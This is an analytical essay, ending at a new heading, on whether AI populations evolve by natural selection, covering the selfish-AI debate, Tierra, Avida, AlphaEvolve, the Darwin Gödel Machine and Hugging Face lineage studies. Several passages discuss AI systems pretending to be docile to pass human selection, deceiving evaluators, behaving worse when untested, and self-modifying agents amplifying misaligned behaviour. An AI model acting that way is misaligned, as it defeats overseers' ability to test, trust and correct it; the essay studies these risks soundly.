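Boudry and Friederich discuss two other differences. AI has so many uses that regulators will struggle to foresee every way it could fail, and even its developers do not fully understand how it works. They answer that regulators and testers will also apply many different criteria, few of which would favour selfishness, and that farmers bred plants for millennia without knowing about DNA. They acknowledge that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

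The example of the law-breaking agent shows how much depends on detection. Suppose that breaking the law raises an agent's profits by 5 per cent a year, and that companies make copies in proportion to profits. Suppose also that the authorities find and shut down a fraction *q* of such agents each year. The law-breakers spread faster than honest agents only if

1.05 × (1 − q) > 1

This requires *q* to be less than about 4.8 per cent. If the authorities catch more than that, the same competition favours honest agents.

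A sufficiently intelligent AI might understand how people were choosing among AI systems and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with a reason to pretend must already be selfish, so pretending cannot explain how it became selfish. They are right about where the trait comes from, but if training had already produced a few selfish systems, pretending could help them get past human selectors and become common.

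### Many breeders and later users

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry agree that breeding differs from uncontrolled evolution, and call the two the breeder scenario and the ecosystem scenario. However, they consider the comparison with livestock too reassuring. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers their objections.

Müller and his co-authors object first that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, so users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread. They think this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that domestication has usually worked this way. Many medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and breeders with different tastes produced many kinds of dogs. He therefore thinks that having many selectors makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

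Whether competition selects for selfish AI depends on how similar the selectors' preferences are. If a thousand hobbyists want different things, their models will diverge, but if nearly all of them enjoy flattery, it will spread without anyone planning it. Boudry's answer also concerns the typical model, while the danger may come from an exception. If each of a thousand independent developers had a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a dangerous strain, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 per cent.

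Their next objection is that later users may undo what the original developer achieved. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for whatever holds people's attention, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers. Boudry accepts that this could cause harm, and compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive. But Boudry thinks the harm still comes from people pursuing profit, not from blind evolution, so calling the products selfish is misleading.

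This is a fair defence of the distinction between breeding and blind selection, but it does little to protect the public from addictive products, which are harmful whether or not anyone calls them selfish. The objection supports Hendrycks's fifth premise only if "selfish" is defined broadly enough to include any trait that spreads at people's expense.

Müller and his co-authors also argue that intelligence is unlike the traits farmers usually select. Breeding cows for better milk does not make them harder to control, but selecting AI for intelligence narrows the gap between humans and AI that allows humans to stay in charge. Boudry argues that intelligence does not bring a desire for dominance, and points out that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control.

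The chess example shows that great skill can exist without such a desire. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent with tools can send messages, spend money and write software. Greater intelligence might not give an agent a motive to escape control, but it would make any such motive more dangerous. The objection therefore applies to Boudry and Friederich's assumption that humans will remain the breeders, but it does not show that selection creates selfishness.

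Müller and his co-authors also disagree with Boudry about deception. They say that AI systems already deceive people in ways that make it hard to tell which ones are safe. Boudry answers that companies retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception lowers fitness. He cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment. Rinehart says that newer models score better on alignment tests, but these scores support Boudry less if the models behave worse when nobody is testing them.

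In their July 2026 reply in *PNAS*, Müller and colleagues argued that evaluation of complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that people will judge systems by their behaviour without understanding what produces it. Tests of behaviour can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. They added that the most useful systems may be harder to control, which makes the problem worse.

Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked like this. For thousands of years they chose dogs by looks and behaviour, knowing nothing about the underlying genetics. Boudry concedes that it "is probably true, and not without risk" that AI is selected this way, but regards this as a return to an older kind of engineering.

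The precedent shows that people can tame an animal without understanding it, but it is weak evidence about rare failures in systems used on a large scale. Suppose an AI model does something disastrous once in every million uses. A developer who tests it 100,000 times has a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If people then use it a billion times, they should expect about a thousand disasters. A dog with a rare tendency to bite endangers only the people it meets, but a company can run the same AI model in many places at once.

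### What the market pays for

Boudry sums up this position in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026): "Everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction." An experiment published later that year shows how much selection pressures can matter.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran markets of 20 AI agents. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 more in each of 25 rounds for answering an arithmetic question, whether or not the answer was right.

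In one market, the researchers fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, wrong answers carried no fine, but agents paid one unit for every *token* (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one that had a reworded version of a profitable agent's instructions. They ran each market ten times.

The two markets were about equally harsh at the start, when the average agent lost 215 units a round in the first and 209 in the second. Accuracy then rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the market with heavy penalties for wrong answers, but fell from 37 to 10 per cent in the market with heavy penalties for words, where the average response shrank from 309 tokens to 160.

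Nobody had rewarded wrong answers, but agents that wrote less also calculated less accurately, so selection for short responses also increased mistakes. The surviving instructions included "Silence is mandatory". In a third set of runs, the researchers removed agents at random and accuracy did not fall, so the rewording alone does not explain the collapse. The agents could not have planned the collapse either, because they had no memory and never learned how the market paid them.

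The opposite results fit Boudry and Friederich's view that the outcome depends on the selection criteria. But the second market shows that people can control reproduction completely and still get a trait they did not want. Biologists have seen this in farm animals and crops. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated species that return to the wild, attributes the effects of domestication to unintended influences as well as deliberate selection.

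Pilgrim and colleagues compare the cheap, inaccurate agents to Hendrycks's selfish AI. The comparison holds only if "selfish" is meant broadly, because these agents took payment for useless answers but did nothing to resist replacement. The researchers also built variation, inheritance and bankruptcy into the experiment, so it is not evidence that real AI markets have them.

Similar side effects occur outside this experiment. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which El and Zou fine-tuned models to win an audience's approval and found that harmful behaviour increased too. This supports the warning from Müller and colleagues about platforms that select for attention, although fine-tuning a model differs from selecting among many.

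The strength of such effects in real markets is hard to predict. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI lineages inherit a tendency to act in an aligned or self-directed way. The paper acknowledges that companies that develop and deploy AI may do much of the selecting, and that several of the model's key quantities are hard to estimate.

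Most real AI systems face pressure to use fewer tokens, because tokens cost money. Pilgrim and colleagues expect inaccurate agents to do badly where customers verify the work, but point out that in some fields customers can't or don't bother to. For example, a client who pays for a legal opinion may not discover a mistake until the case reaches court. Researchers can measure whether buyers check the work they pay for.

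## Which computer systems evolve in the strict sense?

Pilgrim and colleagues had to build reproduction into their simulated market because commercial AI agents do not usually reproduce. Other researchers have built computer systems around reproduction, some to study evolution and others to use it. These systems differ in what reproduces, where new variants come from, what the offspring inherit, and who or what sets fitness. The last difference matters most to the dispute over selfish AI.

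### Parasites in Tierra

Around 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray wrote Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds programs that copy themselves. As Ray explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the memory has room for about 60,000 instructions, and each run starts with a single 80-instruction program that he wrote by hand. This ancestor finds its own beginning and end, reserves an equally long block of memory and copies itself there. Once about 375 programs fill 80 per cent of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts deleting them, usually beginning with old or error-prone ones.

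The programs take short turns on the processor. As they copy themselves, Tierra flips a random bit about once every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, which produces mutants. Ray gave the programs no task, so a variant becomes more common only if it copies itself faster or lasts longer than others.

Parasites usually appear early in a run, and one kind can arise from a single flipped bit. The ancestor has a pattern of four instructions that marks its end and a slightly different pattern that marks the start of its copying routine. If a mutation makes the second pattern match the first, the program calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copies only those. The short offspring has no copying routine, so it cannot reproduce alone. But Tierra lets programs run, though not overwrite, each other's code, so the offspring reproduces by running a neighbour's copying routine.

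In Ray's runs, some 79-instruction programs resisted these parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite then overcame the resistance. Other programs, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, drove the parasites extinct by capturing their processor time and using it to copy themselves. Some descendants of the hyper-parasites could reproduce only beside similar programs, and 27-instruction cheaters invaded these groups.

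Tierra shows that parasitism can arise when nobody selects for it, which supports part of what Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect from the ecosystem scenario. But Ray had written the copying routine, so the first parasite did not have to evolve one. It lost its own and survived by using its neighbours'. Selection also produced a more intricate technique, which programmers call loop unrolling. At the end of a run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop instead of one, so it spent less time checking whether it had finished.

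Ray still influenced the outcome by choosing the rules of the simulated world. If every program gets turns of equal length, short programs have an advantage because they finish copying sooner. When Ray changed the rule to favour long programs, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions.

Ray thinks it matters that the programs copy themselves. If the simulator copies them, its designer also has to decide what to select, and Ray argues that such selection "can never be as creative as natural selection". But Lewontin's conditions do not require self-copying, and the RNA in Spiegelman's experiment evolved even though an enzyme copied it, so Ray's argument is better understood as being about who decides what counts as fit.

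### A complex function in Avida

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created a related system, Avida, in 1993. Their main addition, described in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, lets researchers reward programs with extra processor time for completing chosen tasks, so those programs can copy themselves faster. Avida meets the essential requirements for evolution, according to *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*.

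Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to test whether random mutation and selection could produce a complex function. They chose EQU, which compares two strings of 32 ones and zeros and outputs a one wherever they match. Avida has only one built-in logic instruction, and a program has to use it at least five times, in coordination with other instructions, to perform EQU. The shortest version the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

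Each population began with 3,600 identical programs that could copy themselves but could not perform any logic function. Each program had 50 instructions, 35 of which did nothing. Mutations changed, added or removed instructions at random, about once for every four or five copies of the ancestor. Each newborn program replaced a neighbour or its parent, so the population stayed the same size. In the main experiment, the researchers rewarded programs with faster processing for performing any of nine logic functions. The simplest doubled a program's speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

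After roughly 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU. The researchers then withdrew the reward for one or two simpler functions at a time, in 36 combinations. EQU evolved at least once under every combination, and in 124 of 360 populations in total. That is 34 per cent, compared with 46 per cent in the main experiment, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the researchers rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though these populations tried an average of 21.5 million variants, compared with 12.2 million in the main experiment.

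Because Avida records every birth, the researchers could trace one successful line of descent mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half, but EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed that mutation. In the first program that could perform EQU, removing any one of 35 instructions eliminated the function.

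Lenski and colleagues rewarded the steps towards EQU, which a sceptic could say rigged the result. They answer that evolutionary theory requires such rewards, because a complex trait evolves from simpler ones that are already useful. The answer is sound, but it means that anyone who predicts that selection alone will give AI systems an elaborate way to evade their owners needs to name simpler forms of evasion that would already lead people or machines to make more copies of those systems. No particular step has to be indispensable, since the Avida populations reached EQU by many routes.

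### Evolutionary algorithms with a language model inside

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm does not need programs that copy themselves. Suppose a delivery company wants a short route through 30 stops. In one cycle, the algorithm:

1. calculates the length of each of 100 routes;
2. keeps the shortest 20 and deletes the rest;
3. makes five copies of each survivor;
4. swaps two stops at random in most of the copies.

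The 100 new routes then go through the same cycle. They vary, the shorter routes leave more copies, and copies resemble their parents, so Lewontin's three conditions hold. Selection is as real here as in the moth, but the programmer sets fitness by deciding to score routes by length, so a route can spread only by being shorter than others.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 system, keeps this cycle but does not rely on random changes. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduces it as an "evolutionary coding agent". A user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator, code that scores each new program. Language models modify programs from a database, and only the best correct versions go back into it (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). To preserve variety, the system can keep separate populations or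 keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

Google DeepMind (2025) used two of its Gemini models for the modifications, a fast one to explore many ideas and a more powerful one for better suggestions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) says the loop "mimics natural selection", with the language model supplying the mutations. These mutations are directed variation, because the model processes the existing program and proposes changes meant to improve it.

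*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports a test in which AlphaEvolve searched for methods of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, in 54 different sizes. It matched the best known method in 38 cases and improved on it in 14. For one type of four-by-four matrix, it found a method that needs 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the textbook method and 49 for the algorithm Volker Strassen published in 1969. The programs did not need to preserve themselves to get these results, because the evaluator did not score self-preservation.

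*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Plant breeders do similar work when they learn that selecting for yield alone has spoiled the taste. People outside Google can now set up their own searches with open-source systems such as the one *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents.

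### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs for its users. The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar process to coding agents, which then modify themselves. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, an older theoretical system that would change its own code only after proving the change beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

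The system starts with one agent, consisting of a language model and a little code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and rewrites its code to add it. The modified version is the offspring. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive; otherwise the system discards it. Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, but an agent's chances fall as it produces more working offspring. Agents are never removed from the archive, so selection among them acts only through how often each one becomes a parent.

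The unit of selection was the code around the language model. The model's weights stayed fixed, so the model itself did not reproduce. The agents acquired, for example, more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of faults to fix in real software, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed or altered. The Polyglot figures for these comparisons come from a smaller set of tasks, of which the full system solved 38 per cent.

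| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (smaller set) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The starting agent writes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The version without an archive follows a single line of descent, so it has no population to select from, and a bad modification harms every later agent. It barely improved, even though the same language model proposed the changes. The version in which the starting agent wrote all the modifications did much better, so in these runs the archive contributed more than self-modification. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that gaps of eight points or more are not just luck.

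The system also did worse when it always chose the highest scorer. As in Avida, some useful lines got worse before they improved. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents.

The gains did not always carry over to other language models. When Zhang and colleagues ran both agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of tasks and the starting agent solved 19 per cent. But when they changed the model in the best Polyglot agent, it beat the starting agent by only about one percentage point. Some of what the agents inherited evidently helped mainly with a particular model.

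Each run of the Darwin Gödel Machine produced only 80 new agents, far too few for random mutation to build much. Its language model could generate a whole working feature in one step, whereas Avida's programs took thousands of generations to evolve a function that a person can write in 19 instructions. The system therefore combines real selection with a great deal of design.

The original system used a fixed, hand-written procedure to produce instructions for the next improvement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one of several successors, made that procedure part of the code that agents can rewrite. Its agents gave themselves a lasting memory and ways to track their performance, and these additions still helped when the researchers moved the agents from reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots to grading mathematics. The language model and the tests remained fixed,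 and the researchers do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two other approaches. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. The survey says Live-SWE-Agent can "continuously evolve", but a single agent that changes in place undergoes transformational change, not natural selection.

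### Breeding or an ecosystem?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard the Darwin Gödel Machine as "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario, partly because its agents improve their own ability to write code as well as their test scores. Boudry replies that the system is an automated breeding programme, because humans chose the SWE-bench and Polyglot tests, and success on them largely determines which agents reproduce. He contrasts it with Tierra, where fitness emerged from competition, but adds that even Tierra was open only in a limited sense because its programs could not leave their simulated computer.

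Boudry is right about the tests, but an agent's skill at editing code also affects its fitness, apart from the direct effect of its score. A more skilled agent should produce fewer broken offspring, so its skill affects how many of them survive, as in nature. In the full system, 51 per cent of new SWE-bench agents could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent when the starting agent wrote all the modifications. Zhang and colleagues limited this advantage by giving agents with many working offspring fewer turns to reproduce.

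The same rule kept reproduction under the researchers' control. An agent in the archive could not gain extra turns as a parent by taking a rival's memory or by running a rival's code, as Tierra's parasites did. For the Darwin Gödel Machine to become an ecosystem, its agents would need a way to multiply that did not depend on the researchers' tests and rules. *Hyperagents* reports a small step in that direction, a preliminary experiment in which the system could modify the rule for choosing parents, although humans still decided what counted as good performance.

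The process can be unsafe even if it is called breeding. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out something important, such as safety, self-modification could make misaligned behaviour worse over successive generations. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, recorded every change, and reported no harmful behaviour.

### Why training a single model is not natural selection

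Modern AI systems get most of their abilities from training, so if training were natural selection, nearly all AI would be a product of evolution. The usual training method is *gradient descent*. At each step, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose a model has a single weight, *z*, and its error is (z − 3)². If *z* starts at 0, the error is 9 and its slope is 2(0 − 3) = −6. With a step size of 0.1, the algorithm subtracts 0.1 × (−6) from the weight, which raises *z* to 0.6 and lowers the error to 5.76. The next step raises *z* to 1.08. The algorithm uses the slope to calculate which direction lowers the error, without testing other values of *z*.

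Even if a defender of the claim calls each version of the model the offspring of the version before, the selection term in the Price equation is zero, because fitness and the trait cannot vary together when there is only one individual. The one parent leaves one copy, so average fitness is 1. The copy differs from its parent by 0.6, so the transmission term is 0.6 and accounts for the entire change. Transmission also accounts for all of the change at every later step.

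The two processes do resemble each other mathematically, which may be why the comparison is popular. Suppose that the number of copies an individual leaves rises in a straight line with its trait, so that w = a + bz. The covariance of *w* and *z* is then *b* times the variance of *z*, a measure of how much individuals differ. If copying is perfect, the Price equation becomes

ΔZ = b × Var(z) / W

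The population moves toward higher fitness, and faster where the slope *b* is steeper. Gradient descent also follows a slope, but a programmer sets its step size, whereas the pace of selection depends on the variance. A single model has no variance, so selection cannot change it, though gradient descent can.

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) may offer another useful parallel between the two fields. It compares the limitations of machine learning with those of the Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century theory that joined Darwin's ideas to genetics. But it also describes training as the slow adjustment of a network's parameters, a process that needs no population. So the fact that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct doesn't show that a trained model must have one. Training could still produce such a tendency if it happened to reduce the error.

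*Population-based training* involves selection. Developers train several networks at once, each with its own settings, such as the step size. At intervals, they replace the worst networks with copies of the best and slightly alter the copies' settings. Suppose ten networks score 50, 52, 54 and so on up to 68, an average of 59. Replacing the two worst with copies of the two best raises the average to 62.2. If further training then adds 2 points to every network, the average reaches 64.2. Selection accounts for 3.2 points of the rise, and gradient descent, which appears in the transmission term, accounts for the other 2.

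The copies inherit weights that their parents acquired through training, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit muscles built up at the forge. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) links population-based training to this idea. Inheriting trained weights speeds up improvement without preventing selection, since the best networks still leave more copies than the worst. Population-based training is also a form of breeding, because the developers choose the score.

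The table compares these systems. The last column shows whether they meet Lewontin's three conditions.

| System | Unit | Source of variation | What offspring inherit | What sets fitness | All three conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Self-copying program | Random errors | The parent's instructions | Competition for memory and processor time | Yes |
| Avida | Self-copying program | Random errors | The parent's instructions | Copying efficiency and the researchers' rewards | Yes |
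| Ordinary evolutionary algorithm | Candidate solution | Mostly random changes | Most of the parent's design | The programmer's scoring rule | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve | Program | A language model's edits | Much of the parent's code | The user's evaluator | Yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Code of a coding agent | The parent agent's edits, using a language model | Most of the parent's code | The researchers' tests and rule for choosing parents, plus skill at editing code | Yes |
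| Gradient descent on one model | No population | No rival variants | No separate offspring | Nothing, since no rivals compete | No |
| Population-based training | Network and its settings | Altered settings and further training | The parent's weights and most of its settings | The developers' score | Yes |

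## How would one test whether a population of AI models evolves?

Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine evolve because researchers built reproduction and inheritance into them. Nobody designed the wider population of AI models to evolve, so a claim that it does needs evidence about which models descend from which. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, is a good place to look for it because a developer who uploads a fine-tuned model can name the model it came from.

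A test using these records would have five steps:

1. Name the population and the trait.
2. Measure how closely offspring resemble their parents.
3. Count each model's descendants.
4. Check whether the trait predicts that count.
5. Repeat over several generations.

Researchers have made a good start on the first three steps but have done much less on the last two.

### Choosing a population and a trait

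If the weights are what models inherit, a model's offspring are the models that start from its weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses this rule. A model counts as derived if its developers took another model's weights and trained, compressed or merged them, but not if they only reused its architecture or code.

Even this rule allows several kinds of offspring. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,556,240 model records from Hugging Face to reconstruct a family network of 685,139 models. The network included 243,502 fine-tunes and 270,177 adapters, which are small add-on modules trained while the original weights stay fixed. It also included 124,908 quantized models, which store the weights less precisely to save memory, and 14,455 merges of several models.

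Counting both adapters and fine-tunes gives more than twice as many offspring as counting fine-tunes alone, so it is best to decide what counts as offspring before looking at the results.

The trait must be something researchers can record for each model, such as its licence, its languages or how often it flatters users. The claim that AI is becoming more selfish, for example, can't be tested until someone picks a behaviour to measure.

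### Do fine-tunes resemble their parents?

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models, all those publicly listed on Hugging Face at the time. They identified a model's parent from a tag on its page naming the model it was fine-tuned from. One IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. It had 18 children, but only two had offspring of their own.

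To measure resemblance, the researchers compared the models' metadata, a short structured text that lists details such as task, language and licence. They converted each text into a list of terms, gave rare terms more weight, and scored the similarity of the lists from 0 to 1. For example, if two models have three equally weighted terms each and share two, their similarity is 2/3. The comparison covered only fine-tunes, since adapters and quantized models seldom have offspring and merges have more than one parent.

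Parents and children were much more alike than random pairs of models, so the metadata are heritable. But siblings were on average more alike than parent and child. Random copying errors would not produce this pattern, because if each child independently kept 90 per cent of its parent's traits, two siblings would both have kept only about 81 per cent of them.

Siblings can resemble each other more than they resemble their parent if they change in the same way. Suppose a multilingual model has ten children and eight of them support only English. Then 20 per cent of the children match their parent, but 64 per cent of sibling pairs match. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutations in the population they studied are fast and directed.

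Some of the resemblance between siblings may come from how people make the models' web pages. About 30 per cent of derived models have a model card, the document that describes the model, whose wording indicates that it was generated automatically. Siblings also share a tag naming their parent, which the parent's own page lacks. The researchers found similar patterns when they compared the text of the cards, but cards too are descriptions and may not reflect how the models behave.

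Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used the same dataset to study a trait closer to what models can do, the ability to work with both images and text. Among fine-tunes of models with this ability, 1,005 of 1,526 (65.9 per cent) also had it, compared with 50 of 22,928 (0.2 per cent) among fine-tunes of text-generating models. The trait is therefore strongly heritable, probably because adding vision to a model takes much more work than ordinary fine-tuning. These figures also rely on tags, which can be wrong.

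### Traits that change in one direction

Laufer and colleagues found consistent trends in several traits:

- *Licences* differed in 15 per cent of 320,065 parent–child pairs. They tended to change from commercial or restrictive terms to more open ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence, which forbids some uses, most often gave way to the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which have no such restrictions.
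- *Languages* became fewer, with a strong trend towards English only.
- *Model cards* became shorter. A parent's card was about twice as long as its child's.
- *Tasks* differed in 23 per cent of pairs, for instance when developers turned a text generator into a classifier.

The researchers call these trends "drift". In biology, genetic drift means change due to chance, which is almost the opposite.

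They suggest that the trends are responses to environmental pressures, such as demand for products in English. That may be right, but differences between parent and child models belong to the transmission term of the Price equation, so these differences do not show that English-only models have more fine-tunes than multilingual ones.

### Counting descendants

A model's fitness here is the number of fine-tunes developers make from it in a fixed period, such as its first year. Without a fixed period, older models would look fitter simply because they had been available longer.

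Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, counted the fine-tunes of 4,121 models month by month. They found that 52 of the models, or 1.26 per cent, accounted for 80 per cent of the fine-tunes. They also gave each model a "relative fitness" score, but they calculated it from the number of fine-tunes, so it summarises how well a model has done and cannot explain why.

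The count must include models that leave no offspring, just as a study of natural selection in peppered moths must count the moths that birds ate. In the network that Wei and colleagues built, only 29,286 of about 624,000 derived models, or about 5 per cent, had recorded offspring.

Downloads and likes are poor substitutes for counting a model's offspring, the new models made from it. One company's software may download the same file many times without anyone making a new model from it. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found only a moderate rank correlation, 0.36, between downloads and likes across 66,909 models.

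Researchers found that popular models had longer model cards, but in the family records, cards got shorter from parent to child. If longer cards also lead to more fine-tuning, selection favors longer cards while transmission shortens them. One could test this by counting how often each model is fine-tuned, but not by counting downloads.

### Selection or alteration?

An invented example shows how to separate the two. Suppose that 40 of 100 models have a permissive licence, which lets people use and modify them for almost any purpose. Developers make 200 fine-tunes, 86 from the permissive models and 114 from the others. If every fine-tune kept its parent's licence, the permissive share would rise from 40 to 43 per cent, and that 3-point rise is the selection term.

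But some developers change the licence. Of the 114 fine-tunes of restrictive models, 28 become permissive, while 4 of the 86 fine-tunes of permissive models become restrictive. The net gain is 24 permissive models out of 200 fine-tunes, so the transmission term is 12 percentage points. The final permissive share is 110 out of 200, or 55 per cent.

Permissive models slightly outcompeted restrictive ones, but four fifths of the rise from 40 to 55 per cent came from people changing the licence as they copied. The rise alone doesn't show whether selection favoured permissive licences, because it could also occur with selection against them. If permissive models had produced only 74 of the 200 fine-tunes, selection would have lowered their share to 37 per cent, but a net gain of 36 permissive fine-tunes through licence changes would still have brought it to 55.

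*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) makes the same point with simulations of 1,000 singers who learn songs from the previous generation. Songs became simpler over 20 generations in all three versions of the simulation. In the first, singers with simple songs attracted more pupils. In the second, pupils chose their teachers at random but forgot some details of the songs. In the third, singers with complex songs attracted more pupils, but forgetting outweighed this advantage. The graphs of average complexity looked almost identical, so one would need a record of who learned from whom to identify the cause.

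Records of model families show that licences often change between a model and its fine-tunes, mostly in one direction. To estimate selection as well, researchers would need to compare the average number of fine-tunes per model under each licence.

Researchers would also need to account for models without parents. Cebrian found that about 60 per cent of the models that handle images and text had no recorded parent. A model trained from scratch is like a migrant from another population. If many such models arrive with permissive licences, the share of models with permissive licences can rise without selection or alteration.

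### How a model can become popular by chance

Suppose that two equally good models have one fine-tune each. Each new developer picks an existing fine-tune at random and fine-tunes the model it was built from. A model with more fine-tunes is then more likely to gain the next one, even though no developer judges quality. Once there are 1,000 fine-tunes in total, every split from 1–999 to 999–1 is equally likely, so there is a 20 per cent chance that one model has at least 900 of them.

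This is a version of the *neutral model*, in which people copy at random and no variant has an inherent advantage. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, simulated it with populations of 125 to 1,000 individuals. At each step, every individual copied a randomly chosen individual from the step before or, occasionally, invented a new variant. After 1,000 steps, a few variants were far more popular than the rest.

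The results roughly followed a power law, in which the share of variants with *v* copies is proportional to 1/v^α. The exponent α ranged from 1.46 to 2.01 in the simulations. It was 1.73 for men's first names in the 1990 US census and 1.93 for women's. Wei and colleagues report 1.92 for the number of offspring per AI model, although they fitted it with a different method.

The dominance of a few AI models does not alone show whether selection favoured them or developers chose at random, because various processes can produce power laws. *Random Drift versus Selection in Academic Vocabulary* describes this kind of distribution as one of the neutral model's less diagnostic predictions. In *You Name It*, Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012) found that the distribution of baby names' popularity looks like the result of random copying, but that the rise and fall of individual names is almost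 entirely predictable.

Changes over time are more informative. Random copying generally predicts no correlation between one year's change and the next, according to *Dog Movie Stars and Dog Breed Popularity*, so a trend that continues for years is evidence against random copying.

Newberry and Plotkin (2021) went further in *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* and separated a name's own appeal from the effect of its current popularity. They found that biblical names had an advantage at every level of popularity. Researchers could do the same for AI by comparing models with the same number of fine-tunes, say 50, and checking whether the permissive ones gain more over the next month.

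The comparison should include obscure models too. *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (O'Dwyer and Kandler, 2017) used Australian baby names to show that the most popular variants alone can give misleading evidence about how people copy. This limits the use of existing AI samples. Wu and colleagues, for example, excluded models with fewer than two likes, which removed about 900,000 of the 967,002 models left after their earlier filters. That was reasonable for a study of popularity, but a test of random copying would need those models.

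### Does the trait cause the difference?

Even if models with permissive licences reliably have more fine-tunes, the licence may not be the reason. Famous companies may prefer permissive licences, and developers may choose their models because of the company's name. It would help to compare models of similar size and age from the same company with different licences. Better still, a group of model developers could assign licences at random to a set of new models and count the fine-tunes a year later.

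When a few parents produce a large share of the fine-tunes, a trait is more likely to be associated with fitness by chance. Cebrian found that one model, Donut, was the parent of 28 per cent of the image-and-text fine-tunes that came from image-and-text models, and that the top three parents accounted for 49 per cent. Any trait that Donut happened to have would therefore seem to increase fitness. Because Donut's hundreds of fine-tunes share one parent, they are not independent pieces of evidence.

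There is only weak evidence that the most capable models attract the most use. In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) tested more than 2,000 models from four families. One rarely downloaded version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered 96.0 per cent of a set of mathematics questions correctly, compared with 83.2 per cent for the best popular version. More than 90 per cent of the overlooked models they identified had no documentation of the relevant strength.

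*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) likewise reports that popular models did not consistently outperform less popular ones. Developers cannot select for capability they cannot see, so competition on Hugging Face may favour capability less strongly than the word "competition" suggests. Both studies measured popularity, however, and capability may be more closely related to the number of fine-tunes.

### More than one generation

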